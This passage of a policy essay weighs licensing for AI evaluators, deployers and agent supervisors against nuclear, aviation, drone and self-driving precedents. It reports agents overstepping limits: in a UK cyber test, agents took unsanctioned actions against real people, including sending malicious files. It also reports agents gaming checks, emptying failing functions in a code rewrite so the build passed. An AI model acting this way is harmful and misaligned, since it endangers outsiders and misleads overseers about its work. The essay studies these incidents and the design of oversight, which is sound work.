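The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. This time the internet access was deliberate. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models between July 25 and July 28, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

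UK AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents sent malicious files to real people. Scientific American reports that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do, that some of its prompts contained configuration errors, and that it had no purpose-built system for watching the test live. The software developer Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters.

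Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate the danger. But an evaluator who gives up the sandbox needs another safeguard. A qualified test director could have insisted on a live monitor before the first run, or refused to combine an open connection with disabled filters. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so its staff clearly could stop the agents, but they lacked a way to tell when they needed to.

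When a test of one of its unreleased models needs internet access, Anthropic now intends to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

AISI's incident is also a reason to license government testers. They may be more independent than a company's own staff, but their tests can do the same damage. The NRC requires licenses even for the operators of the test reactor that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, runs in Maryland.

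### Whether an evaluator is an inspector

The main objection to licensing evaluators is that they measure and report but don't decide whether the developer releases a model. The developer can also ignore their findings. On this view, an evaluator resembles a reactor inspector, who doesn't operate the reactor.

Evaluators don't control release, but this is a weak objection to the comparison because operators don't either. A test pilot can't approve an aircraft for sale, and a reactor operator has no say in whether the company builds the plant. Their authority is over the flight or the shift, so the comparison depends on whether an evaluator controls the test while it runs.

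A stronger form of the objection is that much evaluation involves no hazard to control. An evaluator may ask a model a few hundred questions about virology and score the answers, or review a company's safety procedures and interview its staff. If the evaluator makes a mistake, the report will be wrong and may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But the harm then comes through somebody else's decision, as it does when an inspector misses a crack.

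METR's work at OpenAI shows the difference between an audit and a live test. After the break-in, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, reading messages and transcripts the agents had produced. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. The break-in was already over, so the three could not have prevented it, but misreading the transcripts would have given the public a worse account of it.

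However, METR's staff also ran their own experiments, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An auditor who gives a model tools and sets it to work is doing more than auditing, so a license should depend on the activity, not on job title or employer. It would apply to anyone who directs a live test in which a model has tools, reduced safeguards, and a task that could cause harm outside the test if something went wrong. As with the training runs, it would have to cover tests that the evaluator believes are sealed, as Anthropic and Irregular believed theirs were.

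Evaluators fit that definition of an operator well. They act on the hazard by choosing what the model can access, they work while the system is running, and they can stop it. An examiner could test them on sandboxes, monitoring, and stopping rules, but not on the model itself, because a new model is unfamiliar. Regulators license test pilots, who have the same difficulty with new aircraft.

The weak point of this argument is that there may be no single person who does all of this. At OpenAI, the staff who answered the alert did not lead the later response, and in Anthropic's tests the prompt and the network came from different companies. A license would require someone to take charge of the whole test, but a law could also require companies to name a responsible person without requiring an examination. A license would add a check on competence that doesn't depend on the employer, and a penalty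 that still applies when the person changes jobs.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

State legislators have considered rules for AI auditors, but an auditor law differs from an operator license. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before doing certain audits and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrollment would let customers know who the auditors are and make dishonesty riskier, but it wouldn't test whether an individual is competent. To function as an operator license, AB 1405 or Illinois' SB 315 would have to bar unqualified individuals from running live tests. A rule about who may audit a developer wouldn't cover the engineers at OpenAI or Irregular, who weren't auditing anybody.

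In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The terms Anthropic has described don't include any qualification that METR's investigators must hold.

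METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. This work would be valuable, but like accident investigation in aviation, it would begin only after an incident.

Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants are a close equivalent to embedded evaluators. The NRC stations them at every operating plant, where they can watch the control room and question the staff. They don't touch the controls or hold operator licenses for the job, but the NRC puts them through its own training and qualification program. When an AI company voluntarily commits to admitting outside evaluators, there is no such program, so the company and the evaluating organization decide who is qualified. An embedded evaluator who could also halt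 a test would share the test director's role, and the argument for examining the test director would apply to them too.

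## The case for licensing the people who run AI systems in use

When a hospital or a bank uses a finished model, the engineers who trained it and the evaluators who tested it are usually not watching. The deployer's own staff choose the task, decide what the model can access, read its output and can switch it off. Aviation's best-known credential, the pilot's license, applies at the equivalent stage. An airline captain doesn't build the aircraft and may know much less about its engines than the people who did, but the FAA examines the captain because the captain is in charge when something goes wrong on a flight.

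In one respect, the argument for licensing is stronger for AI than for aviation. An airliner does much the same thing for every airline that buys it, but one hospital might use a model to draft appointment letters while another uses the same model to suggest drug doses. The developer can't test every use and often doesn't know how the model is being used. A nurse who accepts a wrong dose can harm a patient that afternoon, while an engineer's mistake in training may never reach anyone. The people who run AI systems can therefore be working directly with an immediate hazard, unlike most training engineers.

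### What the EU AI Act requires of them

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already has rules for the people who run AI systems in use. The main ones apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, as well as the safety components of some products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened one of the rules and postponed others.

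Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too much, interpret that output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe stop is easy to provide for software that ranks job applicants, but harder for an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, because stopping it there could leave both databases incomplete.

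Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the regulator.

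The word "authority" in Article 26 comes closest to describing a pilot's position. An overseer who notices a fault but needs a manager's permission to stop the system arguably lacks that authority. But the Act makes the deployer responsible for suspending use and leaves it free to organize its own staff. The overseer has whatever authority the deployer grants, whereas an airline can't take away the captain's final authority over a flight.

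The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, or recognizing people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But this check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are probably the main users of these systems, so the exception could cover much of the activity the check was written for.

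Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to many more people, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. From February 2025 it required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The version in force since July 27, 2026 requires only measures to support the development of AI literacy, and companies don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union explains that a stringent duty wouldn't suit every company and had created an extra burden, especially for small ones. An examination, by contrast, is meant to guarantee that each person who passes has reached a certain level.

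Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2, 2026 because technical standards and some of the national enforcement authorities weren't ready in time. The articles will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

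Even when they apply, these articles won't create a license. The Act doesn't set an examination for overseers or specify how much training is enough. A deployer that assigns an incompetent overseer risks a fine, but no regulator can stop the overseer from doing the same job for another company. The Act defines an "operator" as a developer, deployer, importer or other party in the supply chain, which will usually be a company.

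The nearest nuclear precedent is the spent-fuel storage site, where the company certifies its own staff but has to test them under a program that the NRC approves. Under the AI Act, a deployer can decide for itself what competence means, at least until a regulator investigates.

### Qualifying on a weapon or a ship

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Armed forces have their own way of deciding who may use dangerous equipment, and it is closer to a license than anything in the Act. US service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they may drive a ship, fire a weapon or, in some cases, do maintenance, according to an essay in TIME. The difficulty of the qualification depends on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much the user will decide alone. Each qualification is for particular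 equipment, like a pilot's type rating.

The essay proposes a similar scheme for civilian users of AI. For the riskiest activities, such as designing biological agents, each qualified user would have a number like the one on a driver's license, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse.

Two other parts of the military system may be more useful for AI than individual qualification. The first is that the military qualifies units as well as individuals. An aircraft carrier and its air wing have to show that they can work together, however good each pilot is. Individual exams probably wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI's responders didn't know what their colleagues had already found, but a joint drill might have.

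The military also separates competence from authority. An officer qualified to release weapons must still get permission from the ship's captain before launching certain types. A company could similarly let a qualified employee run an agent on ordinary work but require a second person's approval before the agent deletes records or sends money.

The main weakness of the comparison is enforcement, as the essay partly concedes. The military owns the equipment, controls who can get near it and can punish people who ignore the rules. A civilian regulator has no such control over someone using a model on a laptop. The essay also accepts that qualifications would keep some people from using the tools, add bureaucracy and differ between jurisdictions, and that they might only inconvenience a determined criminal. It argues that the alternative, relying entirely on regulating the engineering, would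 also be slow and would never be sufficient.

### Drivers of vehicles that drive themselves

Road vehicles show what can happen to a personal license when a machine takes over the driving. The UK government distinguishes systems that can drive safely and legally without human monitoring from those that assist a driver, who must always be in charge, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). With driver assistance, the driver still needs a license and is responsible for the driving.

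Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle that drives itself may have a "user-in-charge", someone aboard who isn't driving but could take the controls. The vehicle can issue a transition demand, a signal for this person to take over. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that in certain circumstances the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, and the company behind the vehicle, often its manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. The user-in-charge will presumably still need a driver's license, since they may have to drive.

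The Act lets the government create a license for "no-user-in-charge operators", who must oversee vehicles that have nobody aboard who can take over. Shoosmiths' *Steering the future* describes this as a set of requirements for companies, so the license would probably belong to the company that runs the fleet rather than the employee in its control room. The government still has to write the regulations, and will use the responses to a consultation on both roles that closed in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport closes consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*.

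Under California testing rules that took effect in 2018, a company could test a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat if a remote operator monitored it. The remote operator had to be a person with the proper class of driver's license for that vehicle, and the company had to train its remote operators. The license showed that someone could drive, which is only part of a remote operator's job, but the company decided whether they could supervise a vehicle that drives itself. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles began revising these rules in 2025.

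The UK scheme suggests a way to sort people who use AI. An office worker who reads and corrects every letter a model drafts is like a driver using driver assistance, and is responsible for what goes out. Someone who starts an agent and waits for it to ask for help is more like a user-in-charge. It would be unfair to punish that person for everything the agent does between requests, but reasonable to require that they be able to take over. People may not be able to notice trouble and step in quickly enough, however, and if they can't, a license would do little good.

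### One engineer and about 50 workflows

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what someone does while supervising many agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software and has more than 22 million downloads a month. He originally wrote it in the programming language Zig, and mistakes in how Bun handled memory kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner thought translating Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust would take a small team a year. Using a then-unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days in May 2026.

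Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents repeated one kind of task. Typically one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. At one stage 64 agents worked at once. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust. He read the resulting guide himself and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. During the run, he read the agents' output for signs of trouble. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

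About two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands. When he later told the agents to get the program to compile, some did so by emptying the functions that contained errors. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. Some of Bun's tests use so much memory and storage that instructions weren't enough, so he also had the operating system limit what they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

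The agents' code eventually passed Bun's existing tests on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor. Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, has used the Rust version in its coding product since June. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change. He has an interest in making Claude look good, but Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Anthropic's product on his own computer. This confirms that the company is using the new code, but not that the code is as reliable as the old.

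Sumner chose the method, wrote or approved the rules, divided up the work, limited what the agents could do to the machine and decided to adopt the result. But he had no practical control over individual lines of code, because nobody can read 1,300 lines a minute. He relied on the tests and the reviewing agents to catch bad code, and on his own reading to catch bad patterns. He also kept redesigning the process while it ran, which a pilot can't do to an aircraft in flight.

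Sumner could intervene during the run, and he had the authority to stop it. It is less clear whether he was acting on a hazard, because the agents worked on a separate branch of Bun's code and a mistake could reach Bun's users only after he and his colleagues adopted the result. If he had let the agents publish new versions directly, the same mistake could have reached users within minutes. The person who supervises agents therefore helps determine how hazardous the job is by choosing the agents' permissions, whereas a reactor operator doesn't choose which controls are connected to the core.

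Sumner's account also suggests two difficulties with a license. First, the agents worked through the night, making 306 changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on May 6. One person can't keep watch for 11 days, so a rule modeled on a reactor's control room would require several supervisors working in shifts, which would remove much of the saving that makes the agents attractive. Second, it is hard to decide what to test. Sumner caught the emptied functions partly because he had written the first version of Bun himself. A general exam on agents could test whether candidates know to start with a small trial and restrict dangerous commands, but not whether they know the particular work well enough to recognize a bad result.

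### Objections and a narrower license

The most common objection is that hundreds of millions of people use AI systems and no government could examine them all. US states already license more than 200 million drivers, so the number alone doesn't rule out licensing. Driver licensing works at that scale because one short test covers nearly every car and police can stop drivers on public roads. People mostly use AI in private and for harmless things, and the burden of requiring a license to ask a chatbot for a recipe would far outweigh any harm it prevented. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could in theory ask for a license number before opening an account, but once it publishes the parameters, it can't check the people who run the model themselves.

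If ordinary users did need a credential, a driver's license would be a closer parallel than a pilot's certificate, because it tests general knowledge and basic skill and most adults can pass. The amended Article 4 is similar in spirit but much weaker, because training is the company's responsibility and nobody has to pass a test. It doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, since the Act doesn't impose a deployer's duties on them.

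A better objection is that users can't change what the developer built into the model. Sumner couldn't remove the agents' tendency to empty out functions that didn't compile, and could only get other agents to reject the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack during testing despite evidence that its target was real, and a customer's staff couldn't have trained that tendency out of it. Pilots and reactor operators can't redesign their machines either, but the FAA has approved the aircraft type and the NRC the reactor before the operator takes over, and the manuals largely describe how both machines behave. The UK similarly plans to authorize self-driving vehicles against a safety threshold, on which the government was consulting until September 9, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

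Most AI models have had no comparable approval, so licensing deployers' staff could do harm if it got them blamed for the developer's mistakes. The UK's immunity for the user-in-charge would be worth copying. A licensed supervisor could be responsible for the task they set, the permissions they granted and their response to warnings, while the developer would be responsible for how the model behaved within those limits.

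The usual reply to the objection about numbers is that a license would cover only high-risk uses or long-running agents. The EU's AI Act already lists high-risk uses and requires a deployer to assign particular people to oversee each system, so a legislature could replace "the necessary competence" with a test that those people must pass. Some of them, such as doctors, already hold a license for their work and might need only an added qualification, like a pilot's endorsement. Recruiters and loan officers often don't have a license to add to, so the change would be much larger for them.

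Licensing one person for each system would also reduce the numbers. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) propose a new profession, the "AI Architect", whose members would have to sign off certain systems both during development and when a company deploys them. The law would put an architect's professional duties above the employer's orders and protect the architect from dismissal for an unpopular decision. An architect could then refuse to sign off a system, as a pilot can refuse to take off. But architects would work mainly before a system is in use or when somebody changes it, so a company would still need someone to watch it from day to day.

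The same paper describes a problem in Canada that any narrow license would face. Every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer for people who meet its requirements, but regulators have struggled to control the work itself because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Supervising agents also overlaps with ordinary office work, so a rule for supervisors, like one for evaluators, would have to depend on the activity.

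How long an agent runs is a poor basis for requiring a license. Sumner's agents worked for 11 days on a separate branch of the code, while an agent with access to a company's bank account could do serious damage in a minute. It would be better to require a license when an agent can take hard-to-reverse actions outside a test environment without a person approving each one. This would also cover many uses that the EU doesn't treat as high-risk, since writing software isn't generally on its list. A company could avoid the requirement by having a person approve each of those actions, although that person might start approving everything out of habit.

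The case for a personal license gets weaker as one person supervises more agents. Someone who reviews each payment before an agent sends it is clearly operating the system, but someone who starts 64 agents in the evening and reads the results in the morning has much less control over any particular action. The UK intends to license the fleet operator for vehicles supervised in roughly that way.

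## The case that no person holds the role

If one engineer can't follow what 64 agents do overnight, a license might give that engineer a title without the control that should go with it. Some people conclude that nobody in AI holds the operator's role, for different reasons. Engineers might make a system so safe that it no longer needs a skilled operator. So many people might share control that singling one out would be unfair. Or the AI system might itself be the operator, and should hold the license. A legislature would license the design in the first case, the company in the second and the AI system in the third.

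### Reactors that don't depend on their operators

The nuclear industry has gone furthest in removing the operator's role through design. On March 25, 2026, the NRC approved Part 53 of Title 10, a new set of rules for commercial reactors, which took effect on April 29. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Part 53 is voluntary, so a company can still apply under the older rules.

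Part 53 creates a class of plant called a self-reliant-mitigation facility, where "mitigation" means limiting the harm once something has gone wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant belongs to this class if the NRC determines, when approving its operating license, that its design meets five criteria.

Four of the criteria each bar the company from relying on human action in a different part of its safety analysis. The plant must meet its safety limits without anyone needing to step in. The company must show the same in its risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how bad the result would be, and in its analysis dividing the plant's functions between people and machines. The extra layers of protection that the NRC expects in case the main ones fail must not depend on any important human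 action either.

The other criterion concerns people who make an accident worse. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. A self-reliant plant may use only safety features that no credible human error, whether an action or an omission, can disable and that don't need manual operation when equipment fails. The company can rely on the reactor's natural behavior, such as a chain reaction that slows as the fuel heats up, or on engineered protections against mistakes.

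At a plant that meets the criteria, anyone whose job may involve the controls is a "generally licensed reactor operator" and works under a single general license. They don't apply for it, and the NRC doesn't examine them individually. Under *Cessation of individual applicability* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the license stops covering people when they leave that kind of job.

The company takes over most of the NRC's work of deciding who is competent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* requires the company to run the training, the examinations and the program that keeps operators in practice. It must ensure that operators can, among other things, interpret plant data, evaluate an emergency, direct maintenance staff and start a shutdown. Anyone who doesn't comply with these programs or the fitness-for-duty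 rules isn't qualified to be at the controls. The company sends the NRC a list of its operators once a year. It must also keep the plant's design within the five criteria, so it can't modify the plant in a way that makes safety depend on an operator.

Under Part 53, a generally licensed operator still handles the controls of a running reactor, must be able to shut it down, and has to pass an examination on that particular plant. But the first feature of the role, direct action on the hazard, is much weaker, because the operator's mistakes are not supposed to be able to endanger the public. The NRC therefore has less reason to check each operator itself.

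### Part 57 and the smallest reactors

On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed going further for microreactors, which produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. To use the proposed Part 57, a company would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. That is about what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

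The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) calls a plant "operator-dependent" if someone has to act to keep the reactor within the accident limit, and the agency would license that plant's operators individually. If nobody has to act, the plant is "operator-independent" and its staff would work under a general license.

At an operator-independent plant, the company would choose the examination methods and the passing standard. The NRC would approve the examination program but wouldn't give or grade the tests, and it would inspect the training program without approving it in advance. The operators wouldn't need a medical check. The NRC could still withdraw a particular person's permission to work under the general license.

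Even at these plants, the NRC would keep an operator with emergency powers. The operator would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately, and could authorize a departure from the plant's license conditions to protect the public. The NRC doesn't expect these operators to have any role in keeping the plant safe, but it would give them this authority because it can't predict every situation a plant might encounter.

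The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to license any individual who manipulates a reactor's controls, however safe the reactor is. A general license is the least burdensome way to comply.

Part 57 would also allow remote and autonomous operation, according to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, and the agency would inspect these plants periodically instead of stationing inspectors there. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the reactors as "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". Part of the motive is financial, as the NRC estimates that the rule would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings.

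The public comment period on Part 57 closed on June 15, and an executive order requires the NRC to issue the final rule by November 23, 2026. In October the agency finalized a separate rule on data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls that the first major change to the NRC's reactor rules finalized under the order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then.

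### Drones without certificated pilots

The FAA proposed something similar for drones in August 2025. Companies that want to fly drones beyond the sight of anyone on the ground have mostly needed case-by-case permission and a certificated remote pilot. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists operator certification among the proposal's main components, but the operator is usually a company, as in the EU's AI Act.

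Under the proposal, no one involved would need a pilot certificate. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee flights and intervene when necessary. The drone would mostly fly itself, and coordinators would give it simple instructions instead of steering. The company would train the supervisor and coordinators. The government would check whether they pose a security threat but wouldn't test their skill.

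The FAA has until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule, and the White House office that reviews regulations has had it since July 10, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The roles will probably survive the review. Pete Meachum, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff, said in July that what the public had already seen was "very much what's coming", as FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports.

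The FAA's reasoning differs from the NRC's. A large drone of any design can kill someone it falls on. The agency is willing to do without a pilot partly because nobody is aboard and partly because it expects equipment and traffic rules to prevent collisions. In some circumstances, a piloted aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. This shifts the pilot's job of avoiding other aircraft partly to the drone's equipment and partly to other pilots. According to AVweb, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and piloted aircraft. So Part 108 is weaker evidence that engineers have made the pilot unnecessary than Part 53 is for reactor operators.

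### Whether an AI developer could meet Part 53's condition

By the standard in the nuclear rules, an AI company could claim to have designed the role away only if it showed that its system stays safe when nobody intervenes and when somebody makes a foreseeable mistake.

No AI developer appears to have published a demonstration like this for a capable agent with access to the internet. The developers' own precautions suggest it would be difficult. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the 2026 break-ins still rely on people to watch and pause tests. The NRC would count this as human action that the safety analysis depends on, and a reactor that needed such action wouldn't qualify as self-reliant. Both companies also want systems that stop a test automatically, which would be closer to the nuclear standard, but an automatic stop works only if it detects the problem.

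The criterion on human error would be harder to meet. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, an ordinary misunderstanding between the two companies was enough to defeat the sandbox, the main safety feature.

AI developers also lack a good way to calculate the worst case. The designer of a microreactor knows how much radioactive material it contains and can estimate how much might escape. The harm an AI model could do depends on the systems it can reach and the people it can deceive, and both change from one use to the next. It is hard to think of a limit for AI that would serve the same purpose as the NRC's limit of 10 metric tons of fuel.

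Narrow uses can come closer. A model that sorts photographs on a computer with no network connection is unlikely to hurt anyone, whatever its user does or forgets to do. An agent whose only access to money is a $100 prepaid card can't spend more than that while its owner is asleep. These limits work even if the model misbehaves, just as a reactor's natural behavior works even if the operator panics. But the card doesn't stop the agent from sending a threatening email. A company could therefore make the case for one setup with fixed tools and permissions, but probably not for a general-purpose model in every use.

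The possibility of one person running a fleet of reactors is an awkward comparison for AI companies whose staff already supervise dozens of agents each. Under Part 57, a reactor company would need NRC approval for its staffing plan, supported by an analysis of what the operators need to do, whereas nobody has to show a regulator anything before starting 64 agents.

A legislature could copy the structure of the nuclear rules by requiring individually examined supervisors for hazardous agents by default. A company could qualify its own staff only after showing an independent regulator that safety didn't depend on those staff. Until then, an examined supervisor would hold the role.

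### Blaming the nearest person

Another argument is that AI systems need human control, but no one person has it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this argument its best-known form in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having had limited control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

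One of her cases is Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Much of the public discussion settled on the simpler explanation of operator error.

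Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the airspeed sensors had failed.

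The same pattern has appeared with AI. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the example isn't a pure one, but Uber had put one person in the car for long, monotonous shifts and had turned off the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving.

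Elish's argument would apply to many of the AI workers in the earlier sections. If the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 had held licenses, a regulator could have suspended those licenses. But the staff probably hadn't chosen the impossible tasks or decided to run the agents without filters. The suspensions might have satisfied the public without penalizing the people who made those decisions.

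The obvious reply is that pilots and reactor operators work inside organizations too. An airline captain depends on mechanics, dispatchers, air traffic controllers and the manufacturer, but captains still need a license. The FAA can penalize the airline as well as the pilot. A captain can refuse to take off, so the responsibility comes with authority.

This reply shows that an organization can have a licensed operator, but it doesn't fully answer Elish. The operators at Three Mile Island held NRC licenses and the Air France crew held pilot's licenses, but they still took a large share of the blame. Responsibility should depend on whether the person could have known about the problem and done something about it. A test director who chooses the network settings and can cancel the run would meet that standard. An employee who has ten seconds to approve each of an agent's actions would not, and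 licensing that employee could make things worse by suggesting that a competent person was in control.

A legislature could respond by licensing companies. A company can do most of what an operator does, since its staff act on the hazard while the system runs and it can stop the system. A regulator can't give a company a written test, but it can audit the company or watch its staff respond to a staged emergency. The main difference is the effect of a suspension. Suspending one operator barely disrupts a company, but suspending a large AI developer's license would cut off all its customers, so a regulator would probably hesitate to do it.

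Nuclear power licenses both companies and individuals, and Elish's argument supports adding a company license better than it supports refusing to license individuals. Part 53 also suggests a way to reduce the risk of scapegoating. It requires the company to train and examine its generally licensed operators, so if an accident shows that an operator was ignorant, it also shows that the company failed in its duty.

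### Software or operator

The strongest reason to say that no person operates an AI agent is that the agent seems to operate itself. It chooses each step and uses the tools, often faster than anyone can follow.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, asked whether regulators should treat AI as software or as an operator. Regulators certify operators by testing them, requiring hours of experience and monitoring their fitness for duty. For critical software, they look at how it was designed and how reliable it is. Lohn's example is automatic braking. In a conventional system, the designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and a reviewer can check the code against those decisions. An AI system, like a driver, makes the decisions on the road, after testing is over, so an examiner can't review them in advance.

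The standards for operators are also less strict than those for software. Aviation's strictest software level allows roughly one failure in a billion hours, while the best image classifiers of 2020 made more than one mistake per hundred attempts. AI has improved greatly since then, but few people would claim that an agent's judgment is nearly as reliable as flight-control software. Over about a century, regulators have designed critical systems to tolerate human error, and such systems might tolerate AI error too.

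Despite these points, Lohn concluded that software standards suited AI better for the time being. He reasoned that operator standards were designed for humans and were hard to apply to anything else, and that AI systems, unlike human operators, are copies of one another. He still thought licensing AI as an operator was a promising subject for research.

The difference matters even when both make the same number of mistakes on average. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one pharmacist with a 1 percent chance of missing a particular rare drug interaction, and the pharmacists' mistakes are independent. On average 10 will miss it, and it is practically impossible that all 1,000 will. Now suppose all the hospitals use one AI model, which also has a 1 percent chance of having this blind spot. The average is still 10, but either no hospital misses the interaction or every hospital does.

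Real copies of a model don't all fail together, because they receive different instructions and their choices are partly random. In Irregular's tests, for example, only a tiny fraction of runs went wrong. But the copies share their weaknesses more than a thousand separately trained people do.

Lohn acknowledges that copying also has an advantage. No regulator has the resources to test every human operator in depth. If the operators are identical, a regulator can test one exhaustively and learn about all of them, and a correction can reach every copy.

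When identical aircraft share a fault, aviation regulators act on the aircraft rather than on pilot licenses. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model. The fault was in the flight-control software, so suspending individual pilots would not have fixed it. The NRC also treats automation as part of the machine. Part 57 would let a reactor change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules don't permit, if it had safeguards such as automatic protective features. The agency would review the control system as part of the plant and would not issue the system its own license.

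### Licensing an AI system as a clinician

The most detailed proposal for treating AI as a practitioner comes from medicine. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra suggested licensing clinical AI much as governments license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes the plan.

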